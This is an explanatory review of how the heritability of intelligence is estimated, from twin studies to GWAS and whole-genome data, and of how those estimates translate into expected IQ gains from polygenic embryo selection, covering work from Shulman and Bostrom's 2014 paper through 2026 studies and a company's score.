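# Heritability of intelligence and embryo selection as a route to superintelligence

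## What heritability of intelligence means and how it is measured

Embryo selection means testing the DNA of several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), ranking them by a genetic prediction and implanting the one that ranks highest. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if parents ranked embryos by predicted intelligence. They concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. The changes could be very large if scientists also learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, because a laboratory could then repeat the selection over many generations without waiting for each one to grow up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow, says in its announcement *New Paper* that it first described this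 repeated version in 2009.

Both conclusions depend on how much of the variation in intelligence is associated with variation in DNA, and on how much of that a clinic could predict from an embryo's DNA. Geneticists estimate these shares in several ways, and the estimates differ considerably.

### The IQ scale and heritability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) reports an average correlation of about 0.3 between different tests. Psychologists treat what the tests have in common as general intelligence, which IQ measures. Test makers set the IQ scale so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Scores follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about 2% score above 130.

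The variance is the standard deviation squared, here 225. Geneticists prefer it because, unlike standard deviations, the variances of independent causes add up. For example, two independent influences that each have a variance of 112.5, or a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, together produce a variance of 225, or a standard deviation of 15 points.

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences. In the simplest model a person's score is a genetic value plus an environmental one, and

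heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance.

"Environmental" here covers everything that is not genetic, including accidents of development and errors in the test itself.

Heritability describes differences within a population, so a heritability of 0.5 does not mean that half of a person's IQ comes from genes. Among people who score 120, the genetic part of their 20-point advantage would average 10 points, but one of them may owe nearly all of it to genes and another almost none. Heritability also does not explain a difference between two groups or limit how much a new environment could change a trait. Height has a heritability of about 0.8, yet white American men were about 9 cm taller than Dutch men in the mid-19th century and about 5 cm shorter by the end of the 20th, a reversal that probably owes little to genes. Average IQ scores also rose in many countries during the 20th century.

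Heritability can change when the environment does. If genes and environment each contribute a variance of 112.5, heritability is 0.5. If more equal schooling and nutrition then halve the environmental variance, heritability rises to 0.67, even though nobody's DNA has changed.

### The twin method

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and have virtually the same DNA. Fraternal twins come from two, and like other siblings they share on average half of the variants on which people differ. Suppose that twins resemble each other for two reasons only, their genes and the environment they grow up in together. Write h² for heritability and c² for the share of variance due to that common environment. The correlation between identical twins is then h² + c², and between fraternal twins ½h² + c². Subtracting one from the other removes c² and leaves half of h², so

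heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation).

If the correlations are 0.80 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.60. The common environment accounts for another 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including test error. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports similar average correlations for general cognitive ability, 0.86 and 0.60, which imply a heritability of about 50% and a common-environment share of about 30%.

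The subtraction works only if growing up together makes both kinds of twins equally alike, which is called the equal-environments assumption. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect test scores, the formula counts the extra resemblance as genetic and doubles it. If such treatment added 0.05 to the identical-twin correlation in the example, the correlations without it would be 0.75 and 0.50, and heritability would be 0.50 instead of 0.60. According to Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, attempts to test the assumption had found no evidence against it. They also point out that the design provides only two correlations, too few to estimate three or more components without further assumptions.

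Conditions in the womb may also make identical twins especially alike, and models of the pooled twin data that allow for this give a heritability nearer 0.5 than 0.8. Plomin and Deary note, however, that spouses' IQs correlate at about 0.40. Fraternal twins therefore share rather more than half of the relevant variants, which raises their correlation and makes the formula underestimate heritability.

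The heritability of intelligence rises with age, even though experience accumulates and DNA stays the same. *From observational to dynamic genetics* summarises pooled data on 11,000 twin pairs, in which heritability rose from 41% in early childhood to 55% in adolescence and 66% in young adulthood. Plomin and Deary give a figure of about 20% for infancy and cite some evidence for 80% in later adulthood. People who call intelligence highly heritable usually have that last figure in mind. Largely the same genes seem to be at work at different ages, so Plomin and Deary think it likely that people magnify small genetic differences by choosing environments that suit them. For example, a child who finds reading easy reads more. The twin method counts the whole effect as genetic. This is less of an error for embryo selection than it sounds, because a child's own variants would start the same process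 if books were available.

### Additive effects and narrow-sense heritability

Selection cannot make reliable use of every genetic effect. An effect is additive when each copy of a variant changes the trait by the same amount whatever the rest of the genome contains: if one copy adds 0.2 IQ points, two copies add 0.4. With dominance, the two copies at one place in the genome interact, so that one copy may do as much as two. With gene interaction, or epistasis, the effect of a variant depends on variants elsewhere. Narrow-sense heritability counts only the additive part:

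narrow-sense heritability = additive genetic variance ÷ total variance.

The distinction matters because a parent passes on a random copy from each pair of genes. Additive effects survive this, but favourable combinations mostly break up. Identical twins share these combinations and fraternal twins share far fewer of them, so the twin formula overestimates narrow-sense heritability when combinations matter. When there is dominance, the formula gives the additive share plus 1.5 times the dominance share.

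If genes affected traits mainly through combinations of variants, identical twins would tend to be more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. Hill and colleagues averaged the correlations for 86 traits in Australian twins and got 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of two to one. For IQ, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.60, a ratio well below two. This evidence is not conclusive, because a shared environment lowers the ratio and could hide some dominance. Hill and colleagues also argue from theory that when a fully dominant variant is rare, almost everyone who carries it has a single copy, so a model in which every copy adds a fixed amount captures nearly all the differences it causes. Even at a frequency of 50%, two-thirds of the variance from such a variant is additive. Genes can therefore interact heavily inside cells and still produce mostly additive differences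 between people.

Genetic variance does not have to be mostly additive. In one of their models, where any one of 100 genes can do the job of all the others, the additive share falls to zero. Plomin and Deary see the lower intelligence scores associated with inbreeding as a sign of some dominance. Still, most of the genetic variance in intelligence appears to be additive, and the 2014 calculation treats it as additive.

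### SNP heritability and GCTA

A clinic has only an embryo's DNA to predict from, so it needs to know which variants matter, and twin studies do not identify them. The cheapest way to read that DNA is with a chip that records several hundred thousand SNPs, which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. SNP heritability is the share of variance in a trait that these SNPs would account for if all their additive effects were known.

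Researchers can estimate it without knowing the individual effects. The usual method in 2014 was genome-wide complex trait analysis (GCTA), which compares unrelated people. *Pleiotropy across academic subjects at the end of compulsory education* describes the procedure. The researchers first calculate how similar each pair of participants is across all the SNPs, adjusting for how common each letter is. They remove anyone whose relatedness to another participant is 0.025 or more, a threshold slightly below the relatedness of second cousins. Then they fit a statistical model to estimate how closely similarity in DNA corresponds to similarity in test scores.

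The signal in GCTA is very faint. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* explains that pairs in a GCTA sample range in genetic similarity only from .00 to .02, whereas identical and fraternal twins differ in similarity by a half. With a SNP heritability of 0.5, a pair at the top of that range would have an expected correlation in IQ of just 0.01. The method works because a sample of a little over 3,000 people supplies nearly 5 million pairs. The estimate does not need the equal-environments assumption, since strangers do not grow up in the same home.

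SNP heritability mainly leaves out the effects of rare variants. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a SNP on the chip can stand in for nearby variants that the chip doesn't read. This works well when the SNP and the unread variant are about equally common. For example, a variant might be present on 1% of chromosomes, next to a SNP whose two letters are equally common. Even if the rare variant always sits beside the same letter, 49 out of every 50 copies of that letter come without it, so the SNP can capture only about 1% of the variance the rare variant causes. The chips also read repeated, missing or reversed stretches of DNA poorly, and the standard analysis ignores dominance and gene interaction.

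SNP heritability is lower than narrow-sense heritability, as expected. *Genome-wide association studies and genetic architecture of common human diseases* reports that common SNPs account for 45% of the variance in height, compared with about 80% in family studies. Geneticists call this gap "missing heritability". One explanation is rare variants, and the other is that twin studies overestimate heritability. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Missing Heritability* shows that researchers have not settled the dispute.

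### The estimate behind the 2014 calculation

Shulman and Bostrom took their figure from a GCTA study published by Davies and colleagues in 2011, which covered 3,511 unrelated older adults from five British groups. According to *Results of a “GWAS Plus”* (Kirkpatrick, McGue and colleagues, 2014), SNPs in that study accounted for 40% of the variance in crystallised ability, which is mostly knowledge and vocabulary, and 51% in fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems.

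The standard error of the 0.51 was 0.11, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.73. A more serious problem is that the Scottish and English participants gave very different results when Davies and colleagues analysed them separately. The Scottish estimate was 0.17 (standard error 0.20) and the English one 0.99 (0.22). *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen's later extension of Shulman and Bostrom's work, reproduces these figures from the study's supplement. The Scottish estimate is compatible with common SNPs having no effect, and the English one, taken literally, leaves almost no room for environment, rare variants or errors in the test. The two are about 2.8 standard errors apart, more than chance would usually produce, so the combined 0.51 is better treated as a compromise between conflicting samples than as a precise estimate.

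Other estimates from the time were lower. *Common DNA Markers Can Account for More Than Half* put the heritability of general cognitive ability at 35% in 3,154 people, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues also arrived at 35%. The first sample consisted of 12-year-olds, so its lower figure is not surprising. But the most precise of these estimates, from a study of more than 6,500 unrelated people in Scotland cited by Plomin and Deary, was also the lowest, at 29% with a standard error of 5 points.

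### GWAS and polygenic scores

GCTA gives only a total, but to rank embryos, a clinic needs to know which letters go with higher scores, and by how much. Researchers estimate this with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), in which they test, one SNP at a time, whether people with zero, one or two copies of a given letter differ in their average score. Because so many tests would produce many false positives at ordinary standards of significance, geneticists accept a SNP only if chance alone would produce a link that strong less than once in 20 million tests.

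Davies and colleagues found no SNP that reached genome-wide significance. Plomin and Deary report that a later study of nearly 18,000 children found none either, and that the largest effects in that study accounted for 0.2% of the variance in intelligence. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect.

Tiny effects are still useful in bulk. A polygenic score multiplies the number of copies a person has at each SNP by the estimated effect of one copy, and adds up the results:

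score = (effect₁ × copies₁) + (effect₂ × copies₂) + …

A polygenic score can include SNPs that fall far short of statistical significance on their own. Davies and colleagues built a score from all their SNPs and tested it on 670 Norwegians whose data they had not used to estimate the effects. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that it predicted less than 1% of the variance, although Davies and colleagues had estimated SNP heritability for fluid ability at 51% in the same study.

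The two results do not conflict. SNP heritability is what a score would achieve if every effect in it were exactly right. In practice each effect is an estimate with sampling error, and a score built from hundreds of thousands of estimates adds up the errors along with the effects. GCTA avoids this because it estimates one total and no individual effects. A common approximation shows how the size of the GWAS comes in:

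variance predicted ≈ h² × h² ÷ (h² + M/N).

Here h² is the SNP heritability, N is the number of people in the GWAS, and M is the number of effectively independent stretches of the genome, roughly 60,000 in people of European descent. With h² at 0.5 and 3,511 people, the formula gives about 1.4%, close to the result of the Norwegian test. A GWAS of 100,000 people would give 23%, and one of a million would give 45%. As N grows, the result approaches 50% but never reaches it.

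SNP scores can approach the ceiling, as they have for height. With data on 5.4 million people, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* identified 12,111 SNPs that together predict 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry, out of the 40–50% that all common SNPs should account for. In people of other ancestries, the same SNPs predict only about 10–20%, probably because the frequencies of DNA letters and the blocks in which DNA is inherited differ between populations. In 2014, scores for intelligence predicted only about 1% of the variance. Shulman and Bostrom worked from the ceiling of about 50%, so the gains they calculated are the most that a perfect SNP score could deliver.

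## How heritability estimates have changed since 2014

Studies with larger samples soon produced estimates below the earlier upper limit of 50%. In 2015, *Genetic contributions to variation in general cognitive function* reported SNP heritabilities of 29% and 28% in two cohorts of about 6,600 and 6,000 people. In 2016, *Genome-wide association study of cognitive functions and educational attainment in UK Biobank* reported 31% for a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, with the standard error down to 1.8 percentage points. In UK Biobank, a database of about half a million British volunteers, 36,035 people had taken the test, ten times the number in the 2011 study. Gwern Branwen pooled the GCTA studies for *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and got about 33%, or 44% after correcting for measurement error in the tests.

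GWAS that combined many cohorts gave even lower estimates. *GWAS meta-analysis reveals novel loci and genetic correlates for general cognitive function* estimated 21.5% from 35,298 people, and a later GWAS of 269,867 people estimated 19%. Some of this further drop is probably due to a change of method. GCTA needs each participant's DNA record, whereas LD score regression, which researchers often use for combined studies, needs only the GWAS results. People inherit some SNPs together with many neighbouring variants, and such a SNP picks up its neighbours' effects as well as its own. If thousands of variants affect a trait, SNPs with more neighbours should therefore show stronger links to it. LD score regression estimates heritability from the slope of this relationship, with a steeper slope meaning higher heritability. Differences in ancestry tend to strengthen all the links about equally,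 so they distort the slope less than they distort a GCTA estimate.

### The largest study so far

*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) is the largest GWAS of intelligence to date, with data on 490,700 people. It reports 620 lead SNPs, which are SNPs that pass the genome-wide threshold and are largely independent of one another. Davies and colleagues found none in 2011.

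Most of the data come from UK Biobank's test of "fluid intelligence", which has 13 or 14 questions. Among the 146,467 people in the analysis who took it at their first visit, SNP heritability was 0.23. Many others took it later, some of them more than once. Including the later tests and averaging each person's scores nearly doubled the sample, to 283,418, and gave an estimate of 0.22. Using only each person's earliest score gave 0.20.

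About 38% of participants never took the test, and those who did were better educated and lived in less deprived circumstances. This selection can distort the links between DNA and scores. The researchers therefore used software to impute, or estimate, the missing scores from patterns connecting test scores to 82 other variables. To check the result, they hid the real scores of a random set of participants and compared them with the software's estimates. The correlation was 0.46, while the scores of people who sit the test twice correlate at about 0.6.

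With the imputed scores, the Biobank sample grew to 455,402, and an earlier set of cohorts brought the total to 490,700. SNP heritability fell to 0.16. Van den Berg and colleagues think this is probably because imputed scores contain more noise than measured ones. Noise adds to the total variance but not to the genetic variance, so the lower estimate does not mean that genes matter less than the earlier figures implied.

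Imputation can also bring in influences that have little to do with intelligence. A first version with 154 variables predicted the hidden scores better than the final version did, with a correlation of 0.52, but its genetic results looked too much like those for the non-cognitive side of educational success. Cutting the list to 82 variables reduced the problem, but the final scores still had slightly higher genetic correlations with education and household income than the measured scores did. Van den Berg and colleagues warn against treating imputed scores as interchangeable with real tests. Still, polygenic scores built with the extra data predicted measured ability better in independent cohorts.

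### Correcting for a short test

A retest correlation of 0.6 is low, and it makes the Biobank estimates hard to compare with those from full-length IQ tests. Psychologists use this correlation to estimate a test's reliability, the share of variance in test scores that reflects real differences and not measurement error. If the errors are unrelated to DNA, they enlarge the total variance and leave the genetic variance as it was. Dividing by the reliability reverses this:

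corrected heritability = observed heritability ÷ reliability.

If a test has a reliability of 0.61, real differences between people account for 137 of the 225 points of variance on the IQ scale. A SNP heritability of 0.22 corresponds to a genetic variance of 49.5, or 22% of the total. This is 36% of the variance from real differences, so the heritability corrected for measurement error is 0.36.

The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to DNA, which van den Berg and colleagues say nobody can prove. It also assumes that people's scores differ between sittings only because of error. If some people's abilities changed between sittings, the formula treats that change as error and corrects too much. It probably overcorrects slightly in any case, because the 0.22 comes partly from averages of several sittings, which are more reliable than a score from a single sitting.

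The test also measures intelligence only partially. It correlates at only about 0.55 with general cognitive ability as measured by better tests. Measurement error explains part of the shortfall, but even an error-free version would correlate at only about 0.55 ÷ √0.6 = 0.71. So 0.36 is the SNP heritability of whatever these few questions measure consistently, which overlaps with IQ but isn't identical to it.

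### Direct effects and population effects

The genetic variants that a GWAS links to higher scores do not necessarily cause those scores. Geneticists call the overall association a population effect, and they call the effect of a person's own variants on that person's trait a direct effect. Embryo selection depends on direct effects, because embryos from the same couple have the same ancestry and would grow up in the same family.

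Ancestry can link a variant to test scores that it doesn't affect. For example, a variant that happens to be more common in a region with good schools will be associated with higher scores. Researchers adjust for broad differences in ancestry, but local differences can remain. The family environment can have a similar result. Suppose a variant makes parents read more, and their reading raises their children's scores. The children often inherit the variant too, so in a GWAS the effect of the parents' reading looks like an effect of the children's own copies.

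Assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners like themselves, also distorts GWAS estimates. When people with high scores have children together, the children tend to inherit score-raising variants from both parents. These variants therefore occur together more often than they would by chance, and the estimated effect of each one includes part of the effects of the others.

Comparisons within families remove most of these problems, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies a child receives. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, compared siblings. If one sibling has two copies of a letter and the other has one, the family average is 1.5, and the analysis tests whether the deviations of +0.5 and −0.5 go with differences in the trait. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues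 (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, compared children with their parents, and inferred the DNA of missing parents from that of other relatives. Van den Berg and colleagues used the same approach on a small part of their sample. The SNP heritabilities for cognitive ability were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Study | From population effects | From direct effects |
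|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | 0.24 (0.031) | 0.14 (0.043) |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.186 (0.016) | 0.188 (0.027) |
| van den Berg and colleagues, first-visit test | 0.23 (0.009) | 0.21 (0.094) |

Only Howe and colleagues found a clear drop. In their data, the effects of SNPs on cognitive ability were 22% smaller within families. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so this shrinkage alone would reduce heritability from 0.24 to about 0.15 (0.24 × 0.78²). Tan and colleagues did not replicate the drop. They note that Howe and colleagues included many SNPs that had been inferred with low confidence, which may have affected the results. But the direct estimates of 0.14 and 0.19 are only about one standard error apart, so chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval around 0.21 runs from about 0.03 to 0.39, which is too wide to help resolve the disagreement.

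Even where the two totals match, a GWAS may misestimate many individual effects. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* reports a correlation of only 0.49 between direct and population effects for cognitive ability in UK Biobank. Tan and colleagues think the main cause of such mismatches across traits is leftover differences in ancestry, which would raise the estimated effects of some SNPs and lower those of others.

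Volunteer selection may also hide some of the bias. If people with either high-scoring genes or a privileged background are more likely to join a study, the two will be less correlated among participants than in the population, and population effects will look too small. Tan and colleagues found signs of this for cognitive performance, so the near-equality of 0.186 and 0.188 may come partly from biases that cancel out.

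The most precise direct estimate is 0.19. If the tests used for it were about as unreliable as UK Biobank's, correcting for that would raise it to about 0.31. If they were more reliable, the correction would be smaller.

### Whole genomes

All these figures leave out most of the contribution of rare variants. To measure it, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used whole-genome sequences from 347,630 unrelated UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. They applied a refined form of GCTA to 34 traits, using about 40 million variants, including some found on only one chromosome in 10,000. For the fluid-intelligence test, they estimated a heritability of 0.328 (standard error 0.027).

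They also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, and got 0.405 (0.036) for this test. The sequences thus accounted for about 81% of the heritability estimated from relatives, compared with an average of 88% across all the traits. The remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The 0.328 estimate depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for ancestry and geography. They first adjusted for 240 statistical measures of ancestry, then grouped participants by place of birth into as many as 100 clusters. Without the full correction, local geography significantly inflated the estimates for fluid intelligence and education. According to the geneticist Sasha Gusev's essay *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, on the blog The Infinitesimal, estimates for the two traits started at 48–61% and fell to 40–43% after the adjustment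 for ancestry, 38–40% with some geographic clustering, and 32–34% with more. The same adjustments made almost no difference to the estimates for height.

Gusev points out that nobody knows whether 100 clusters are enough. With too few, local differences in schooling still inflate the result, while too many may remove real genetic differences, such as those that arose because able people moved to the same places and had children there. Comparing people within families would avoid the problem, but whole-genome data on enough families do not yet exist for intelligence.

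Some rare variants have large effects. Van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare damaging variants are associated with lower scores, typically by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, or about 4 to 15 points on the IQ scale. But for each gene, no more than about 220 of the 438,285 people in the sample carried such a variant, so together these variants explain little of the variation in the population.

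### The gap between twin and DNA-based estimates

Gusev argues that the "missing heritability" never existed and that twin studies overestimate heritability. Part of the argument rests on sibling regression, which tests whether sibling pairs who share more DNA are also more alike. Siblings share half of their variable DNA on average, but some pairs share slightly more and others slightly less. Another method, relatedness disequilibrium regression, compares people from different families while accounting for their parents' DNA.

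Gusev averages each method's heritability estimates over many traits. The average is about 30% for sibling regression, relatedness disequilibrium regression and the whole-genome study, but 50–60% for twin studies of the same traits. Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate narrow-sense heritability by roughly a factor of two because they count the effects of shared environments as genetic. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer expects the figure for IQ to end up below 30%.

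These averages are a poor guide to the heritability of IQ because most of the traits are physical, such as blood counts and cholesterol levels, and the sibling-regression study in Gusev's comparison did not include any cognitive traits. Van den Berg and colleagues still give 0.6 to 0.8 as the heritability of general intelligence, citing twin and sibling-regression studies. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, only one sibling-regression study has covered IQ, and its estimate of 75% was very uncertain.

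Defenders of the twin figures also point out that the Biobank test is unreliable. Astral Codex Ten reports that correcting for this raises the whole-genome estimate for intelligence to about 55%. The same correction raises the estimate based on relatives from 40.5% to 66%, which is within the twin range. But neither figure comes from comparisons within families, so both could still include some effects of upbringing and ancestry, and the correction would magnify these along with the genetic effects.

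Results for education make a high heritability for IQ harder to accept. Gusev cites a sibling-regression study of about 80,000 pairs that estimated the heritability of educational attainment at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. Astral Codex Ten observes that if IQ were more than 55% heritable and education less than 10%, intelligence would seem to have little influence on how far people get in school. Gusev's explanation has difficulties too, because twin studies also give higher estimates than DNA-based studies for traits such as white blood cell count, which people do not use to choose their partners.

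Gene interaction could account for part of the gap between twin and whole-genome estimates. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares the gaps for height and body mass index. Height has a heritability of about 0.8 in twin estimates and 0.7 in whole-genome estimates, while the figures for body mass index are about 0.7 and 0.3. The paper suggests that interactions and dominance may explain much of the difference for body mass index. Gusev accepts that interactions may matter for body mass index, but not for the average trait. Answering the question for IQ would require a large study of siblings who have taken a good test.

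The 2014 calculation used SNP heritability, so it does not depend on whether the twin figure for IQ should be 0.3 or 0.8. The best direct estimate for common SNPs is about 0.19, or perhaps 0.3 after correction for test error, compared with the 2011 estimate of 0.51. If interactions explain the rest of the twin figure, selection could make little use of that part. The dispute over the twin figure would matter more if clinics could predict the effects of rare variants, because the ceiling on their predictions would then be closer to the full narrow-sense heritability. Wainschtein and colleagues estimate that including rare variants could improve the predictive power of polygenic scores by up to 20%.

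## How choosing one embryo turns heritability into IQ points

A clinic chooses among one couple's embryos, which are siblings and so differ less than strangers do. To express heritability as a gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom therefore had to work out how much of the predictable variation occurs within a single family.

### The 2014 calculation

For each gene, a child receives one of each parent's two copies at random. The child's expected genetic value is therefore the average of the parents' values, and chance puts each child above or below it. If people choose partners at random, the average genetic values of couples have half the variance of individual values, just as the average of two dice has half the variance of one die. The children as a whole vary as much as their parents did, so the other half of the genetic variance must come from differences between children of the same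 couple.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that SNPs could predict half of the variance in IQ, or 112.5 of the 225 points. Half of that, 56.25, lies between siblings, and its square root is the standard deviation:

predictable standard deviation among embryos = 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points.

The remaining step is to find how far the highest of several embryos stands above the average. If someone draws two numbers at random from a bell curve, the higher one lies on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean. With ten draws, the highest lies 1.539 above it. Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples to get their results, but multiplying these expected maximums by 7.5 gives the same figures:

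| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Average gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 24.3 |

The gain is the difference in expected IQ between the chosen embryo and one picked at random from the same couple. It does not depend on the parents' own scores. If a couple's children would average 110, the best of ten embryos would average 121.5 on these assumptions. Shulman and Bostrom treated ten embryos as roughly the practical limit, because clinics usually created fewer and a larger number would take several cycles of IVF.

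All these figures are upper limits that assume a perfect polygenic score. The scores available in 2014 predicted about 1% of the variance and would have added at most 1.6 points when choosing from ten embryos. The calculation also leaves out assortative mating, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged. When people with high scores have children together, couples differ more from one another, and differences between siblings make up less than half of the variance.

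### A formula for imperfect scores

A more general version of the calculation works for any score:

gain = expected maximum × 15 × r ÷ √2.

Here r is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ due to direct effects, and dividing by √2 accounts for the smaller spread of scores among siblings. For a perfect polygenic score, r² equals the SNP heritability. If that is 0.5, r is 0.707, and 15 × 0.707 ÷ √2 again gives 7.5 points.

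The gain is proportional to the square root of heritability, so halving the heritability reduces the gain by only 29%. With the current direct heritability estimate of 0.19, the ceiling for ten embryos falls from 11.5 points to 7.1, or to about 9 after correction for test error. The square root also reduces the effect of better prediction. If rare variants raised the variance predicted by 20%, the gain would rise by about 10%.

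Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain than the one before, because very high scores are rare in a bell curve. About one embryo in 44 scores more than two standard deviations above the couple's average, but only one in 741 scores more than three above it. To double the gain from choosing among ten embryos, a clinic would need either a score that correlates twice as strongly with IQ or more than 500 embryos.

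### The first test with real genomes

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) replaced the perfect score with a real one. They used the DNA of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, paired the men at random as if they were couples, and simulated the DNA of each pair's children. Their polygenic score came from a GWAS of 234,569 people and predicted 4.3% of the variance in the men's test results.

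Among ten simulated embryos, the one with the highest score had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average. With five, the typical number of usable embryos from one IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points. The general formula gives similar figures: 3.4 points for ten embryos and 2.6 for five. Both calculations overstate the gain because they use the score's accuracy among unrelated people, and the score predicts less accurately within families.

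Karavani and colleagues also estimated that 1,000 embryos would yield only 1.7 times the gain from ten, whereas the expected maximums in the table above imply 2.1 times. Their figure is lower because they used a simple approximation, in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. This approximation understates the gain from very large batches.

The result for any one child is very uncertain. To see how selection might have worked in real families, the researchers looked at height in 28 families with about ten adult children each. Their height score predicted 24% of the variance, far more than their IQ score did, yet the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average.

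One worked example for IQ uses a score that predicts 15% of the variance. If the parents have average IQs, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. Even this range assumes that the score and the parents' IQs together account for everything heritable about intelligence.

A score four times as predictive as the one from 2019 would double the gain, to about 6 points. The same research group, Carmi Lab, wrote in *Questions and answers on our paper* that larger studies would probably raise the gain for IQ substantially in the near future.

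### A company's score

Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, published a test of its own score in 2026. Its researchers built the score mainly from UK Biobank data and added GWAS results for genetically related traits. They left Biobank's siblings out of the data used to build the score so that they could test it on them.

In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the score had a correlation of 0.406 with results on the fluid-intelligence test, which amounts to 16.4% of the variance. When the researchers compared siblings with each other, the direct correlation was 0.355. Test error lowers a correlation in proportion to the square root of the test's reliability, so they divided 0.355 by √0.607 and got 0.456. They repeated the analysis on 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10, who had taken a battery of ten tests, and got 0.408 after correction. Weighted by precision, the two samples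 average 0.448. The gains are then:

- best of ten embryos: 1.539 × 15 × 0.448 ÷ √2 = 7.3 points
- best of five embryos: 1.163 × 15 × 0.448 ÷ √2 = 5.5 points

Without the correction, the Biobank figure of 0.355 gives a gain of 5.8 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The corrected figure is more relevant to parents, because an embryo's DNA affects the child's ability and not the luck of a test day. The result also does not depend on this one short test. When the researchers estimated general ability from eight Biobank measures, the direct correlation was still 0.44.

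Herasight has a commercial interest in a high figure, and it did not disclose its algorithm or the weights in the score. All three of the journal's referees initially asked for the full algorithm. When the company refused, two accepted its decision, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the details were included. The journal published it without them, and the editor acknowledged in a note that nobody can independently verify the score's predictive power without those details.

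The claimed accuracy is at least possible, since it is about 70% of what SNPs could predict on this test. A score would need data on roughly 650,000 people to reach that accuracy, according to the approximation based on GWAS size. Herasight had fluid-intelligence test scores for 182,276. Results for related traits may have made up the difference, but outsiders cannot check how.

### How much of the prediction survives within families

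Herasight's score kept about 88% of its correlation when tested between siblings instead of unrelated people. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*. They used data from a British twin study on 6,972 unrelated people and 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins, though fewer had taken cognitive tests at any given age. In early adulthood, their score correlated 0.30 with general cognitive ability among unrelated people but only 0.15 within twin pairs. For height, the correlation fell only from 0.61 to 0.53.

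A direct correlation of 0.15 implies a gain of about 2.4 points from ten embryos. Mistakenly using the correlation for unrelated people would double that estimate. Much of the gap between the two correlations seems to reflect differences in family circumstances. Across cognitive and educational traits, the within-family correlation averaged 57% of the one for unrelated people, and 78% after Lin and colleagues adjusted for the families' socioeconomic status.

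Their score came from a 2018 GWAS, and they did not correct for test error, so its low correlations are weak evidence of what newer scores can do. But these limitations don't easily explain the halving. Test error should lower both correlations by roughly the same proportion, and Herasight reports that a score based on the same GWAS also held up well among UK Biobank siblings. Differences in who volunteered may explain part of the conflict. If UK Biobank's recruitment makes the link between genes and family background look weaker than it is, as Tan and colleagues suspect, scores will appear to lose less predictive power within families there than in the more representative twin study. The twin result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.23 for the adult correlation of 0.15.

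In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, Sasha Gusev estimated the maximum IQ gain from choosing one embryo, using the direct SNP heritability of 0.14 that Howe and colleagues had found. In a simulation of 100,000 families with ten embryos each, the maximum gain was 6 points, and the gain with the best polygenic score then available was about 3.5 points. Gusev considers even 6 points small, because one person's results on two tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

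Herasight's 7.3 points exceed Gusev's ceiling of 6 because Herasight corrected for test error and Gusev did not. Without that correction, Herasight's figure is 5.8 points. If the tests behind the 0.14 were as unreliable as Biobank's, correcting for that would raise Gusev's ceiling to about 7.8 points.

### Fewer embryos and weaker scores

Only embryos that could become a child count toward the gain. One IVF cycle typically yields three to eight viable embryos, and many embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. Karavani and colleagues put the proportion at 35% for women aged 35 and 60% for women aged 40. Of ten embryos from a 40-year-old, about four would therefore have the right number, and the gain with Herasight's score would be 4.9 IQ points instead of 7.3.

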